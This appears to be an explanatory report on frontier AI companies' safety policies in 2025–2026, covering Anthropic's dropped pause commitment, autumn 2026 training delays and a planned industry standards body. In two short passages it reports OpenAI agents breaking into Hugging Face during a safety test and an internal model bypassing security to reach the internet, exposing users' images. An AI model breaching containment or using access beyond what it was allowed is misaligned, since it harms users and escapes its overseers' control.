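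Karnofsky also thought the promise to pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a model too dangerous could do the company enormous damage, so they were under pressure to find that it wasn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed the rest of the world into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone that they are dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the risk. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that people would see a pause then as crying wolf.

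In response to the charge that Anthropic was starting a race to the bottom, he argues that a later retreat would have been worse. If the company had waited until the promise became inconvenient and then used its exception, other developers would have learned that they could scrap such promises without consequences. He hopes that others will adopt similar policies, since he doesn't believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

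This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's decision, but it implies that a leader's example has limited influence. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, pausing, the most expensive safety practice, would not spread by example, however prominent the first company to pause.

### What other companies did next

GovAI first reacted negatively to the new policy but viewed it more favourably on closer reading. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But it worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing, without publishing more about their risks in return.

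Many companies had no such commitment to drop, since most of the later frameworks METR compared in March 2025 lacked conditions for halting development. Other retreats came too early for Anthropic's revision to have caused them. xAI, for example, removed the hacking thresholds from its framework in August 2025.

OpenAI's most visible changes after February were additions. According to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site InfoQ, Amodei mentions in a footnote to his November essay that OpenAI began assessing the risks of its internal training and use of models in summer 2026. Anthropic had promised a few months earlier to report on some of its own internal models. The timing is consistent with OpenAI copying Anthropic, but GovAI notes that Anthropic's reports contain roughly the information that California and the European Union expect from developers anyway.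 On 18 November OpenAI also published a framework for managing safety throughout a frontier model's life.

DeepSeek's December policy bases its tiers on competitors' models, so a competitor's behaviour can relax a developer's duties, as it can under the Western exceptions. But DeepSeek's policy doesn't require the competitor to have been careless.

These cases don't support GovAI's fear, but they don't rule it out. A company could quietly soften the wording of an old framework, or leave the wording unchanged but become less willing to keep its promise to pause. Comparing each framework before and after February would reveal only the softer wording, which could result from changes in the law or in competition as well as from Anthropic's influence.

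### Autumn 2026

Events in autumn 2026 provide a second test, mostly of whether advances in safety practice spread. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give embedded evaluators access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

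Altman responded within a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. This is unusually good evidence of copying, because Altman referred to Amodei's proposal and promised to match it. But he added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei but did not make a similar promise.

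All of these companies faced the same pressures. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the American government was negotiating release standards with developers. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. Days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

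OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that this followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed security measures to reach the internet. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that one agent used a gap in OpenAI's restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images.

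Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the new essay in which Amodei says Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He says no incident prompted the decision. If either company copied the other's delay, Anthropic was the follower, contrary to the usual account of who leads on safety.

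A delay by one company may slow the field by less than the full delay, because a rival may make the next advance first. That advance is held up by the length of the delay or by the nearest rival's lag, whichever is shorter. If the leader waits six weeks and the rival is three months behind, the advance comes six weeks later. If the rival is only two weeks behind, the advance comes two weeks later and the rival takes the lead. This assumes that the rival neither slows down nor speeds up in response.

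Anthropic also began experimenting with a delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model immediately helps build a stronger one. He proposes that the law eventually require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, which could rise over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI had suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the score is hard to compare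 between companies and misses some of the gains from models that reason step by step. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The timing suggests a response to Amodei, but the contents were not new. OpenAI had published its framework 12 days before his essay and its proposed measure eight days before it. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had shown employees three proposals for slowing down that the industry had already discussed.

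| Step | Best explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to embed evaluators | Copying | Altman endorsed Anthropic's plan and promised to do the same within a day. |
| Calls to slow down in September | Response to shared events | OpenAI had discussed the subject for weeks, amid incidents, resignations and government talks. |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's training delays | Separate decisions, though copying is possible | OpenAI acted after security incidents. Anthropic acted later and said that no incident was involved. |
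| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One company's initiative | Anthropic introduced it as its own experiment. |
| OpenAI's proposals of 30 November | A mixture of all three | They came hours after Amodei's essay but built on earlier work and industry discussions. |
| The planned standards body | Joint agreement | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing it together. |

Even the case of copying is uncertain, because the three companies had been talking privately before Amodei published his September essay. Altman may already have known about the idea and decided to support it. The promise also passed between two leading developers, so it isn't evidence that the practice would reach companies on the periphery.

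### The standards body

The idea for a standards body came from Google DeepMind. In July its head, Demis Hassabis, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release, similar to the body through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

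Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set rules for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce the rules.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but Meta and Nvidia resisted. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the oversight body. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says that public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled a draft White House order to regulate AI through a public-private body. The White House then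 told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

Smaller companies object to who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked whose interests they would protect. Others fear that the standards could keep out competitors, especially companies that let anyone download their models. Meta and many of those companies would probably escape the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

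Gomez's objection shows how differently leading companies can influence smaller ones when they act together. In the Race to the Top, a smaller company adopts a practice because a competitor's example makes it attractive. If customers or governments came to require the new body's approval, the smaller company would have to comply whatever it thought of the example. The practice might then spread faster, but resentful companies could end up doing only what the auditors check.

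Outsiders may also shape the rules. The working group has discussed possible scientific advisers including Barnes of METR and Christiano, who founded METR's predecessor, although it had not approached everyone on its list. If either took the post, outside evaluators' ideas could reach the whole industry through the standards, without a developer having to endorse them first.

### Whether Anthropic has raised standards or sped up the race

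Amodei argues in his November essay that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. He says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. The best evidence that others followed is that safety frameworks spread to other companies and then into law, and that immediately after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, OpenAI did too. That promise was demanding because it lets outsiders watch a company's unreleased work.

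Karnofsky adds evidence from Anthropic that a public commitment can change what a company does as well as what it publishes. He believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse for biological and chemical weapons without something like its safety framework. Researchers developed the classifiers largely because of the pressure the framework created, and many departments had to cooperate to make them work. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

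Mowshowitz objects to the strategy because he thinks that by competing to build the most powerful AI, Anthropic encourages its rivals to build it faster as well as more safely. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so bringing other companies up to them would do little to make up for the extra speed. He also points out that Amodei himself says a company needn't be in the lead to influence others.

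Anthropic's February policy supports part of this criticism. The company dropped its promise to pause because it expected competition to hurt a developer that stopped alone. Its own example had evidently not made it confident that rivals would stop too. A six-week delay later in the year shows that it can still accept some disadvantage, but that is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

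Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing its shares. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81 billion. That gives the company more room to absorb a delay, but also more money to spend on the AI race.

If Anthropic's presence sped up the field enough to raise the risk from every developer by 25%, its example would have to cut the risk from each by 20% just to cancel this out, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If developers responsible for only half of the risk followed the example, they would have to cut theirs by 40%.

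Nobody has measured how much Anthropic accelerated AI development, or how much safer the practices that spread from it have made AI. Estimating the acceleration would require knowing how quickly OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies would have advanced if Anthropic had never existed. Amodei can reply that they would have raced each other anyway, in which case the extra risk might be small, but Anthropic's success may have persuaded them to invest more. Companies that adopted only the outline of a safety framework may have gained very little from it. The case for Anthropic's strategy is therefore strongest if its competitors were already moving almost as fast as they could and adopted its practices in substance.
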